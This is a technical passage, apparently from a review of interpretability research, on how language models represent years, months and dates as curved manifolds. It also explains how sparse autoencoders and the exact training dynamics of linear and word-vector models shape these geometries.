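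Theorem 1 requires isometry, meaning that distances along the manifold are proportional to distances within the concept; the right order alone is not enough. The years don't meet this condition when distance is measured in calendar years, because the curve is stretched towards the recent end. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year by log(2019 − year), choosing 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the measured distances fit a straight line with a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

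The second result is weak evidence for the theory. If the years lie in order along a smooth curve, the distance between two years can be defined as the length of curve between them, which makes the isometry perfect by construction. Such a metric exists for any concept with one dimension, so the test can count against the theory only if researchers fix the metric beforehand. The simplicity of the formula is still some evidence, since it summarises a hundred years with a logarithm and an end date.

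Even so, a Pearson correlation is a poor way to distinguish rival formulas. If the manifold followed the logarithmic scale exactly, its distances would still correlate at about 0.93 with those on an ordinary calendar scale. Distances on a scale that ends in 2030 correlate at 0.998 with those on the scale that ends in 2019, so the fit is not evidence that the stretch is connected to GPT-2's release. A more demanding test would keep the formula, set the end date from each model's training data, and check whether the stretch moves in models trained in other years.

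The evidence for the order of the years is stronger, because the order comes from the calendar rather than from a fit, and stretching the scale does not change it. The evidence is also stronger for dates, which passed the test with the obvious circular metric at a correlation of 0.97. At large distances, their cosine similarities stopped tracking the metric, but Hypothesis 2 allows for this because it applies only locally. For colours, Modell and colleagues call isometry "weakly plausible".

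In the OpenAI model, they generally found isometry with a simple metric only after projecting the vectors onto the first few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components are noise, since these often show clear structure, and suggest that similarity in the model is richer than a circle of dates. The isometry is therefore a property of the projected vectors, and the number of components is another choice for the analyst. They also acknowledge that noise can create a false link between two distant parts of the manifold, which ruins the distance estimates, and that researchers often have to prune such links by hand. For a concept such as emotion, there may be no reasonable metric to start from, and a model might even use distances that match no human understanding of the concept.

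Modell's later method doesn't require a metric. It still assumes a continuous one-to-one map, and it also assumes that the concept's vector adds to everything else in the activation and that the concept's value is statistically independent of the rest of the meaning. Independence is a strong assumption for real text. For example, famous songs from 1955 and 2015 differ in genre and vocabulary as well as date, and the method could attribute some of those differences to time.

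### Why a curve might bend

A concept with one dimension could lie along a simple arc, but the observed curves wind through several dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that this winding lets linear maps compute more functions of the concept. The extra functions could be useful because linear maps are a large part of how one layer passes information to the next.

Suppose a later layer has to detect whether a song dates from the 1960s. If the vectors lie along a straight line, a linear readout can separate earlier songs from later ones, but it can't separate the sixties from both the years before and the years after. If the vectors have one coordinate proportional to the year z and another proportional to z², a linear map can compute 25 − (z − 1965)², which is positive exactly between 1960 and 1970. To make every polynomial up to degree p readable in this way, Modell and colleagues use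 a curve in p + 2 dimensions, with one dimension for each power of z from 0 to p and one that keeps the vector's length at one.

Modell's later findings in Llama 2 7B fit this idea. After a suitable rotation, the linearly readable functions of a work's release date roughly pick out single decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and those of a place's location pick out many individual US states. Some of these functions are easier to predict from the activations than the date or the coordinates themselves. Adding vectors that trace the time manifold also pushed the model's answers about release dates towards a chosen year, so the model uses at least part of the manifold.

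In this functional account, networks arrange representations to get the most out of linear maps. Modell and colleagues call this a "sensible working hypothesis" and don't show that training selects such arrangements. Taken strictly, the hypothesis also predicts the wrong shape, a simplex, because that is the shape from which linear maps can read the most. If seventy years had seventy linearly independent vectors, a linear map could read every function of the year, including whether it is a prime number. An untrained lookup table starts close to that arrangement, so this kind of usefulness doesn't explain why training would bring neighbouring years together. Something else must do so, which might be the statistics of the text or the need to share a limited number of dimensions with thousands of other concepts. The argument also leaves out the nonlinear operations in later layers, which could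 compute z² from z when needed.

### Why interpretability starts from assumed structure

Modell and colleagues begin by assuming a structure, as most interpretability methods do. This is partly because a method that could fit any shape would find one in every cloud of points. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) openly treat their hypotheses about representations as assumptions that make a search possible, and leave it to experiments to determine whether networks satisfy them.

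Another obstacle is that concepts are hard to define formally. Simon and colleagues ask the reader to write a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values. People invented deep learning because nobody could write such a function. To derive the representation of "dog" from the training data, a theory would first need a mathematical definition of a dog in those data. It is much easier to take the concept as given, label some examples and find where their vectors lie. Years and dates appear so often in this literature partly because they already have numerical values.

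There is also a practical reason. Anyone can download the final weights of an open model, but its training history is available only if the developer published checkpoints, as with OLMo-2 and Pythia. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most studies of a network's internal circuits examine one model, often at a single checkpoint. A researcher with only one set of weights cannot tell what different training might have produced.

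### The geometry built into a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are the field's main search tool, and their design builds in an assumption about what they will find. An encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W and sets negative results to zero, which gives a list z of non-negative numbers. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as zD, where each row of the dictionary D is a direction. Training minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where R penalises many or large nonzero entries in z. Researchers call each entry of z, together with its detector in W and its direction in D, a latent.

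A latent responds when x lies far enough along the detector's direction, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. The decoder represents every activation as a sum of fixed directions with non-negative weights. Dooms and colleagues conclude that the latents reflect the geometry built into the method instead of the structure of the data. They draw on a 2025 paper by Hindupur and others about the assumptions behind such encoders.

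The seven weekdays might be represented as evenly spaced points on a flat circle. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, usually with two active at a time. Seven latents, one for each day, can reconstruct the seven weekday points exactly with only one active at a time. The penalty therefore favours the seven latents, even though the four describe the whole circle. A researcher who then inspects the latents one by one will find one for Monday and one for Tuesday, but no sign that the two belong to a circle.

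Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an autoencoder's latents can represent a manifold. They call it capture when a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and tiling when different latents cover different regions of the manifold. In an artificial test, they embedded 48 known shapes, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions, mixed a few at a time to form each input, and trained autoencoders with 512 latents. Capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four latents per input. With fewer, it split the shapes across unrelated latents, and with more, it assigned many overlapping latents to the same points, which they call dilution.

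They trained five common types of sparse autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. For years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the final digit, which respond once every ten years, and others for the decade. For weekdays, autoencoders that keep only the strongest latents divided the space by angle, whereas those with a standard penalty divided it with straight boundaries. These differences come from the autoencoders, since the activations were the same in each case.

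*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, the company behind the study by Bhalla and colleagues, has a more striking example. Words that rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve in a language model, ordered from perfect rhymes such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". The essay lists 23 latents that together rebuild the curve. An automated system labelled them as detectors for words beginning with "Hor", proper names containing "tor", human evolutionary history and so on, with no mention of rhyme in any label.

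Tiling may also explain a known weakness of these tools: two autoencoders trained from different random starts can learn different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a circle has many equally good tilings. Each training run may settle on a different one. They can partly recover which latents belong to the same manifold by modelling which ones respond together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one responds. In a small test on colours, weekdays and temperatures, this method recovered the right groups, but grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by direction in their search for circles. They may therefore have missed many manifolds, and the number found so far is a poor guide to how common manifolds are.

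Dooms and colleagues instead use latents that respond to squares, such as (w · x)², and to weighted sums of squares, so a single latent can outline an ellipsoid. This replaces one built-in geometry with another. A square has the same value for x and −x, so on a circle of months centred at the origin, these latents would have the same values for January and July. Still, when they trained autoencoders with different built-in geometries on the same activations, the dictionaries differed but picked out the same subspaces. Because the methods make different assumptions, their agreement is better evidence than the output of any one of them, though it supports the claim that a concept occupies a particular subspace more than any claim about the pieces inside that subspace.

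Some researchers doubt that directions or manifolds are the right unit of description. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued for using the single neuron instead. The newsletter thezvi quotes his estimate, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons serve one main function when a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. The newsletter cautions that this figure is not directly comparable with earlier, far lower ones. Single-purpose neurons would also be compatible with manifolds, since many neurons that each respond to a few neighbouring years could together represent years along a curve.

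### Description first, or training first

Researchers who collect manifolds without explaining them have a reasonable defence, which is that the field lacked the facts until recently and better tools will now supply them. Goodfire compares this stage of the field with Darwin's early work, and quotes his remark about "grinding general laws out of large collections of facts". The order of events so far supports the defence. Engels and colleagues published the circle of months in 2024, and Karkada and colleagues derived one in simpler models in 2026. Simon and colleagues, whose main goal is a theory of training, cite this sequence as an example of how interpretability research gives theorists specific things to explain.

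Biderman and colleagues also cite Darwin, but for a prediction he made. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and inferred that a moth with a tongue of that length must exist. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. Interpretability researchers rarely make such risky predictions. Biderman and colleagues think most of the field's work establishes what a trained network computes and neglects why the network came to compute it.

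Biderman and colleagues illustrate the harm of this neglect with neurons that respond to a single class of image. These neurons looked like a promising way to understand a network until experiments showed that such selectivity harms performance. A later study of training explained this result by showing that the selectivity is left over from an early stage and the finished network doesn't need it. A manifold could also be left over from early training, and describing its shape wouldn't reveal that. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders give plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, so findings from these tools need to be compared with results from an untrained network.

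Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability relies on and that a theory of learning should derive or correct: features correspond to directions, features and circuits sit in identifiable parts of the network, only a few features and circuits matter for any one input, and complex computations are built from simpler ones. The theory would have to derive these assumptions from the statistics of the data and the course of training, and find the conditions under which they fail. Theorists have begun to do this for single directions.

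Modell and colleagues have in effect stated what remains to be derived for manifolds: why the similarity of two values should depend only on the distance between them, and where that distance comes from. The years in GPT-2 would be a good test. A theory based on how often each pair of years appears together in text would have to predict the stretch towards the present without using the activations.

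## Networks whose training by gradient descent can be solved exactly

To derive the shape of a representation instead of assuming it, we have to follow the weights from their random starting values to the end of training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) does this for linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear operation between layers. A linear network with one hidden layer computes W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the hidden layer changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. The hidden layer also gives the network internal representations, the vectors W₁x.

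### The mode equation

Saxe and colleagues train the network to minimise squared error on pairs of inputs x and correct outputs y. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. Twelve months, each entered as a list of eleven zeros and a one, meet this condition if they all appear equally often. Everything the network can learn from the data is then in the correlation matrix C, the sum of yxᵀ over the examples. The singular value decomposition splits C into modes:

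C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern v over the inputs with a pattern u over the outputs, and the singular value s measures the strength of the association. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

where τ is the inverse of the step size. These equations mix all the weights together. They separate if the starting weights are aligned with the modes, so that each input pattern feeds its own direction in the hidden layer, that direction feeds only the matching output pattern, and the directions for different modes are perpendicular. Each mode then needs just two numbers, a weight p into the hidden layer and a weight q out of it:

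τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

This is the two-weight model abx again, with a target of s instead of 1. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the mode's strength a = pq obeys τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). The solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting strength. The curve is S-shaped. The strength grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ while it is small and levels off at s, and it passes half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

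If one mode has s = 3 and another has s = 1, and both start at 0.001, the stronger mode reaches half its final strength at about 1.33τ and the weaker one at about 3.45τ. At 1.33τ the weaker mode has 1.4% of its final strength. At 2τ the stronger mode has 98% of its final strength and the weaker one has 5%.

The hidden layer causes this order. With a single weight matrix starting from zero, each mode would follow a = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) and reach half its final value at t = 0.69τ, regardless of s. With two layers, each layer's weight grows at a rate proportional to the other's, so early differences between modes widen.

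Aligned starting weights are a special case. From other starting weights, the modes compete and the equations are hard to solve, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights. The network had to learn 1,000 properties of 32 items arranged in a family tree, and the formula predicted the learning curves reasonably well. A network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved much like the linear one, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

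### How a representation gains dimensions

The mode equation also gives the hidden vectors. The hidden vector for input i has the coordinate √aₖ(t) vₖ(i) along the direction for mode k, where vₖ(i) is the ith entry of that mode's input pattern vₖ. The Gram matrix of the hidden vectors is therefore the sum of aₖ(t)vₖvₖᵀ over the modes. The data determine its eigenvectors vₖ, and training changes only the eigenvalues aₖ(t).

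If the outputs a network must predict for two months overlap by an amount that depends only on the gap between the months, the input patterns are sine and cosine waves through the year. Each frequency except the highest contributes a sine and a cosine with the same singular value. Suppose the pair with one cycle a year has s = 3, the pair with two cycles has s = 1, and the other modes are ignored. At 2τ the twelve hidden vectors lie on an almost flat circle, and the second pair holds about 2% of the variance. By the end of training it holds 25%, and the loop has bent into two more dimensions.

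A circle appears first, rather than a line, because its two modes have equal singular values. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves that when training starts from small random weights, modes that share the largest singular value grow together while the rest stay small. In a network with few hidden units, the representation may first form an ellipse, because the random initial weights favour some direction in the plane of the circle. The ellipse becomes a circle as both modes reach the same limit.

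Karkada and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, in which a linear model trained on synthetic data from a periodic lattice developed circular hidden representations. The experimenters built the periodicity into the data, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary text has it.

The size of the hidden layer limits how many modes the network can learn. If the hidden layer has N units and the data have more than N modes, gradient descent settles only where the network has learned the N strongest. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which the loss falls in at least one direction.

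### Word vectors from a table of co-occurrences

The model behind word2vec is also a two-layer linear network, but it uses a logistic loss instead of squared error. Training raises the inner product x of two words' vectors when the words appear near each other in the text, using the loss log(1 + e^(−x)), and lowers it for randomly chosen pairs, using log(1 + e^x). Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the total loss is smallest when each inner product equals the pointwise mutual information log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. But vectors with 200 numbers each can't reproduce all these values for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so the result doesn't determine which vectors training finds.

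*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for a simplified loss. It uses one vector per word, whereas word2vec keeps two, one for the word's role as the central word and one for its role as context. It also replaces the logarithms in the loss with quadratic approximations, so log(1 + e^(−x)) becomes log 2 − x/2 + x²/8, which is accurate when x is small. Finally, it weights the word pairs so that each has the same total influence, for example by dividing by Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ. This reduces the influence of frequent words such as "the", as word2vec does by discarding many of their occurrences.

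After these changes, completing the square turns the loss for each pair into (x − M*ᵢⱼ)²/4 plus a constant, with

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M* measures how much more often than chance two words appear together, and it is close to mutual information for pairs that appear together about as often as chance predicts. If two words appear together three times as often as chance predicts, M* is 1 and the mutual information is 1.10. If they never appear together, M* is −2 and the mutual information is minus infinity.

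With the word vectors as the rows of W, the total loss is ‖WWᵀ − M*‖²/4 plus a constant. Training now amounts to matrix factorisation, the search for the W whose inner products best match a given table. A standard theorem gives the answer. If V holds the eigenvectors of M* for its d largest eigenvalues, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds those eigenvalues, which must not be negative, the best d-dimensional vectors are

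W = VΛ^(1/2),

up to a rotation. Each word's coordinate along component k is its entry in the kth eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the kth eigenvalue. The condition on the eigenvalues is easy to meet. For 10,000 words from Wikipedia, M* has 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, and the model needs only 200. Anyone with the word counts can therefore compute the geometry without training a model.

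The training process can also be solved. When training starts from very small random weights, the variance along each component follows the mode equation, with the component's eigenvalue λ replacing s and λt replacing 2st/τ. The derivation drops terms that become negligible as the starting weights shrink, and Karkada and colleagues conjecture that it can be made fully rigorous.

They trained both word2vec and the simplified model on two billion words of Wikipedia. The first three components had much the same meanings in both models, roughly people's names, government and geography, while components around the hundredth were hard to interpret. They also tested the vectors on completing analogies and on ranking pairs of words by similarity, scoring the similarity rankings by their rank correlation with human judgements.

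| Source of the word vectors | Analogies completed | Similarity, MEN test | Similarity, WordSim353 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, gradient descent | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M*, direct factorisation | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Mutual information, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Mutual information | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

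### What gradient descent adds

The second and third rows of the table compare gradient descent with a direct eigendecomposition of the target matrix. The scores are nearly the same, as the theory predicts. The direct method took about ten minutes on a home computer, while training took hours. For these models, the final shape comes from the data and the loss, and gradient descent is one way to compute it.

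The failure of mutual information doesn't contradict this, because it mainly reflects the choice of target. The bottom row uses the same algorithm as the third on a different matrix. The enormous negative entries for pairs that rarely occur together dominate a least-squares fit to mutual information. Karkada and colleagues instead take the failure as evidence that gradient descent matters, because word2vec would need far longer than any realistic training run to approach the table of mutual information.

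Gradient descent sets the order in which components appear, and therefore which ones are present when training stops. A large model stopped early has roughly the same vectors as a smaller model trained to the end, because both contain only the strongest components. The number of components can affect how useful the vectors are. Karkada and colleagues studied differences between word vectors, such as "went" minus "going", which should all be similar if the model has a consistent direction for this grammatical relation. A few strong components supply most of the common direction and many weaker ones add noise, so the direction first became clearer and then less clear as the number of components grew.

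Even the order in which a model learns the modes depends on how the loss weights errors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a simplified model that predicts the next word. The model learns the modes at different times with plain squared error, but all at the same time with a suitably weighted squared error.

In networks with two separate weight matrices, gradient descent also determines whether a loop of hidden vectors ends up round or squashed, which can't be determined from the predictions alone. Saxe and colleagues point out that when training starts from small random weights, the two matrices end up contributing about equally to the result, so the loop stays round. In a linear network that starts with small weights, training therefore produces the balance that Du and colleagues obtained by capping the weights.

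### When the hidden vectors barely move

Large starting weights can lead to a very different outcome. In the two-weight model with s = 1, if p starts at 10 and q at 0, training ends at about p = 10.0005 and q = 0.1. The weight into the hidden layer, p, changes by only 0.005%, so nearly all the learning happens in q, the weight out of it. The error shrinks at a rate of about p²/τ whatever the value of s, so strong modes are no longer learned first.

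Theorists call this the lazy regime, in contrast to the rich or feature-learning regime, in which the hidden vectors change substantially. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) studies exact solutions between the two extremes in deep linear networks. In the lazy regime, the vectors for the twelve months would stay near the corners of the simplex where the random initial weights put them, and training would fit the calendar through the output weights alone. Such a network could predict well without arranging the months in a loop. The loops in language models are therefore evidence that these words' representations were not learned in the lazy regime.

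### From one saddle to the next

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea of ordered learning to a wide class of networks. They treat a layer as a sum of similar units, which may be neurons, the small filters of a convolutional network, or attention heads. A network with three units can compute the same function as one with two, for example if two of its units have the same input weights and split the output weight between them. When the smaller network has zero gradient, so does the larger one, usually at a saddle. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. The weights can therefore move from one saddle to the next while the network behaves as if it had gained only one unit.

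This produces a loss curve with long plateaus separated by sudden drops. Linear networks gain modes this way. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, convolutional networks gain filters, attention models gain heads, and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, gain kinks in the function they compute.

The reason for the order differs between architectures. In a linear network, it comes from the singular values of the data. If they are all equal, the network learns every mode at once and only the first plateau remains. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual normalisation, the order comes from small differences between the starting weights. If each unit has one weight v that grows according to dv/dt = v², then v = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is its starting value. A unit that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 at t = 999, when one that started at 0.0009 is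 still below 0.01, so a lead of about 10% has grown to more than a hundredfold. Simulations agreed with this explanation. In linear attention, plateaus persisted when the relevant values in the data were equal, and extra heads shortened them. Extra units had little effect in linear networks.

For a circular concept such as the months, a linear network learns the sine and cosine at the same time because they share a singular value. If an attention model learned the two waves with different heads, it could presumably learn one well before the other, and the months would lie along a line until it learned the second.

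Zhang and colleagues' results about saddles hold for deep networks, but their analysis of the path between saddles covers only two-layer linear models and two-layer quadratic models, in which a unit's output depends on the square of its weights. For the path in deep networks, they rely on simulations and a conjecture. A tanh network starts out much like a linear one and then probably leaves the path, because scaling the input to a tanh unit doesn't scale its output by the same factor. Large random starting weights generally prevent the staged behaviour. The loss curve alone is a poor guide to whether a network learns features, because a linear network that starts with large, low-rank weights can learn them even though its loss shows a fast exponential drop with no plateau.

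*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) takes another approach to ReLU networks, building them from modules that are linear networks so that the exact solutions apply to each module.

### A substitute for gradient descent in deep networks

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training of a deep network with a sequence of eigendecompositions, a method it calls Neural LoFi. The method is based on an idealised network that trains one layer at a time and whose later layers have much smaller initial weights than earlier ones. Let z be the current representation and y the correct label. To a first approximation, gradient descent then pushes each neuron's weights w towards the average of yz and multiplies them by e^(cBt), where B is the average of yzzᵀ over the examples, c depends on the neuron and t is training time. The exponential amplifies the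 eigenvectors of B with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

Neural LoFi computes these eigenvectors directly. At each layer it projects the representation onto the average of yz and the leading eigenvectors of B, applies random weights and a nonlinearity, and passes the result to the next layer. The selected features are simple functions of the previous layer's output, and their squares correlate strongly with the label. Because each layer starts from the features selected by the layer before it, the network can build a complicated function in simple steps.

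The method also accounts for the amount of data. With few examples, the leading eigenvectors of B are mostly noise. A feature emerges once its correlation with the label exceeds the noise. On real images, Dandi and colleagues predicted roughly how many examples each feature would need. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short. When they trained a real network one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the features Neural LoFi had selected for it.

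These tests used image classifiers, mainly early in training, and the derivation assumes no skip connections, the links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. So the derivation can't be expected to give the shape formed by a language model's representations of the months. It supports the idea that the early stages of gradient descent behave like an eigendecomposition, even in networks with several nonlinear layers.

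### Transformers trained with Adam

Large language models are transformers, which stack attention layers and layers of neurons with skip connections around them. Several assumptions behind the exact solutions fail for them. Attention and the neurons are nonlinear. Some words are much more frequent than others, so the inputs to the lookup table are not equally strong. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, which can keep falling as the weights grow, even after the predictions are right. The starting weights are small but not vanishingly small. This last difference may matter little, since Karkada and colleagues found good agreement in word2vec even with its standard starting weights.

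Karkada and colleagues also used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually train transformers with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones.

Adam undermines the argument for the order of learning. In an idealised version of Adam, every weight moves at the same speed and the gradient determines only the direction. If the modes with s = 3 and s = 1 start from equal weights, both grow along the same curve, but the weaker mode finishes first because it stops at a weight of 1, while the stronger one continues to √3, or about 1.73. In a real network each weight contributes to many modes, so this reversal need not occur. But the change of coordinates that separated the modes no longer works, because Adam treats each weight separately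 and its steps change if the axes of the weight space are rotated.

The final shape depends less on the training algorithm. In the simplified word-vector model, every solution with the lowest loss has the same Gram matrix, so Adam would give the same geometry as gradient descent if run for long enough. In a transformer, the loss constrains the geometry less, and the balance between layers that kept the loop round in linear networks may not hold.

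The checkpoints that Li and colleagues studied allow a rough comparison with real training. In a linear network that starts from small random weights, the hidden vectors first spread over many dimensions, then collapse onto the strongest modes, and then expand as the network learns weaker modes. The first two phases they found match this collapse and expansion. The loss in their checkpoints fell almost steadily, which is also possible in a linear network if many small steps overlap. But the mode equation does not produce their third phase, in which variance concentrated again, because a mode that has reached its full strength stays there.

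## How word statistics shape the representations of months, years and places

In the word-vector models of the previous section, training finds the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table M*, and these determine the geometry. To explain the loop of months, Karkada and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on symmetry, measure the counts for the twelve months in real text and prove what eigenvectors a table with such counts has.

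### From counts to a circle

In Wikipedia, "January" appears near "February" about as often as "November" appears near "December", after allowing for how common each word is. Karkada and colleagues turn this regularity into an assumption called translation symmetry. Each word i in a concept has a position xᵢ, such as its place in the year, and

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C̃(dist(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

The probabilities are those in the definition of M*, and the function C̃ can take almost any form, as long as it depends only on distance. For months, distance is measured the shorter way round the year. Each entry of M* equals 2(y − 1)/(y + 1), where y = Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), so the entries are also a function, C, of distance alone.

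The 12 by 12 block of M* for the months is then circulant, since the row for February is the row for January moved along by one place. Its eigenvectors follow from a short calculation. Number the months from 0 to 11 and take the wave vⱼ = e^(iθj), which turns through the same angle θ each month. It completes k whole turns in a year, so θ = 2πk/12. Multiplying this wave by the block gives month j the value

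Σₐ C(a) vⱼ₊ₐ = vⱼ Σₐ C(a) e^(iθa),

where a runs over the twelve possible gaps. The two sides are equal because moving a months along the wave always multiplies it by the same number, e^(iθa). The sum on the right doesn't depend on j, so the block only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Gaps forwards and backwards have the same C, so the sine parts of the sum cancel and the eigenvalue is λₖ = Σₐ C(a) cos(2πka/12).

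A wave and its mirror image share an eigenvalue, and adding or subtracting them gives a cosine and a sine. The twelve eigenvectors are therefore one constant, five cosine-sine pairs with one to five cycles a year, and a single wave that alternates between +1 and −1. Centring the vectors removes the constant and leaves the rest as they were. If the model has enough dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, month j has the PCA coordinates

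√(1/6) [√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …].

The first two coordinates trace a circle in calendar order. They come first only if λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. This holds because of how the counts in Wikipedia fall off with distance, and symmetry alone wouldn't ensure it.

Under these conditions, the inner products of the vectors equal the entries of M*. January's vector lies near February's because the two words appear together unusually often, and showing this requires no theorem about waves. The proof also describes the whole shape, component by component, from a function with very few parameters. The calendar order comes from the symmetry of the text, which Karkada and colleagues measured but did not derive.

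### A worked example for the months

The measured counts for months fit an exponential, C(Δ) = e^(−Δ/σ), plus smaller terms for going round the year more than once. (April can appear near the January before it or the January after it.) The paper gives the year a length of 2, so σ = 0.5 means that the association falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every three months. For many evenly spaced points, the amplitude of the nth pair of waves is

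aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn.

Its square equals the pair's eigenvalue, up to a common factor. Karkada and colleagues also give an exact formula for a finite number of points. For twelve months with σ = 0.5, the two formulas give the following values.

| Cycles per year | aₙ², limiting formula | Share of variance, limiting formula | Share of variance, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pair) | 0.288 | 61% | 56% |
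| 2 (pair) | 0.092 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 (pair) | 0.043 | 9% | 10% |
| 4 (pair) | 0.025 | 5% | 7% |
| 5 (pair) | 0.016 | 3% | 6% |
| 6 (single wave) | 0.011 | 1% | 3% |

The loop is therefore far from a flat circle. On a flat circle, the centred vectors for neighbouring months would have a cosine similarity of 0.87 and those for opposite months −1. In this example the values are 0.47 and −0.43, because over 40% of the variance lies outside the plane of the circle. The second pair of components, with two cycles a year, makes the loop rise and fall twice. In three dimensions this gives the saddle shape of a Pringle crisp, which also explains the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw along the third component in Mistral 7B.

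The exponential fits the counts well except on the diagonal of the table, which records how often a month appears near itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every diagonal entry adds that amount to every eigenvalue, so the order of the waves stays the same. But their shares change, and a large enough addition would make the eigenvalues nearly equal and turn the loop into something close to a simplex.

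The assumption about negative eigenvalues also fails in practice, because about half the eigenvalues of M* for Wikipedia are negative. A model with separate word and context vectors then gives the word vectors the geometry of |M*|, which has the same eigenvectors as M* but the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The months' block of |M*| is also nearly circulant. Karkada and colleagues still fit C to M*, which is simpler, so they usually predict the relative sizes of the loop's components correctly but get its overall size wrong.

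### Years and other sequences with two ends

Years don't wrap round as months do. Their block of M* still has constant diagonals, but the waves from the previous calculation are no longer its eigenvectors, because the sequence of years has two ends. For the exponential function, we can still find the eigenfunctions. Let x run from −1 at the first year to 1 at the last. Applying the operator (1 − σ² d²/dx²)/2σ to e^(−|x|/σ) gives zero everywhere except for a spike at x = 0, so this operator undoes multiplication by the table. The table therefore has the same eigenfunctions as the second derivative, which are sines and cosines. The conditions at the two ends determine their frequencies.

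After centring, the odd-numbered components are sines whose frequencies k satisfy tan k = −σk. The even-numbered components are cosines, shifted to average zero, whose frequencies satisfy tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). The amplitude formula stays the same, but the frequencies are no longer whole multiples of π. For σ = 0.5, the first four frequencies are about 2.29, 3.47, 5.09 and 6.48, and the corresponding squared amplitudes are 0.433, 0.249, 0.134 and 0.087.

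No two of these eigenvalues are equal, so the years should take shape differently from the months, whose first two waves share an eigenvalue and can form a loop almost at once. In the solvable word-vector model, the time a component takes to appear is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The years' first component therefore appears alone and arranges the years along a line. The second, which bends the line into a U, takes about 1.7 times as long to appear as the first, and the third takes about 3.2 times as long. This sequence is an inference from the formulas, and no one tracked the vectors as they formed.

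Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in vectors for the years 1700 to 2020. The curves have kinks at the two World Wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the counts for those years break the symmetry. The waves are weak evidence for the theory because a random walk also produces them, but their amplitudes and frequencies can distinguish the theory from this artefact. The random walk is the limit of these formulas as σ grows, and its first component holds 61% of the variance, compared with 35% at σ = 0.5.

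Under an exponential, the squared distance between two nearby years also grows in proportion to the gap between them, as in a random walk. This has no practical effect on real years, which are discrete, but it means that the best-fitting form of the symmetry theory lacks the smoothness that Modell and colleagues' theorem about lengths assumes.

Exact translation symmetry makes every one-year step the same length, so it also doesn't explain the stretch towards recent years found in GPT-2. The actual counts in GPT-2's training text may well contain such a stretch, but then they wouldn't be exactly translation-symmetric.

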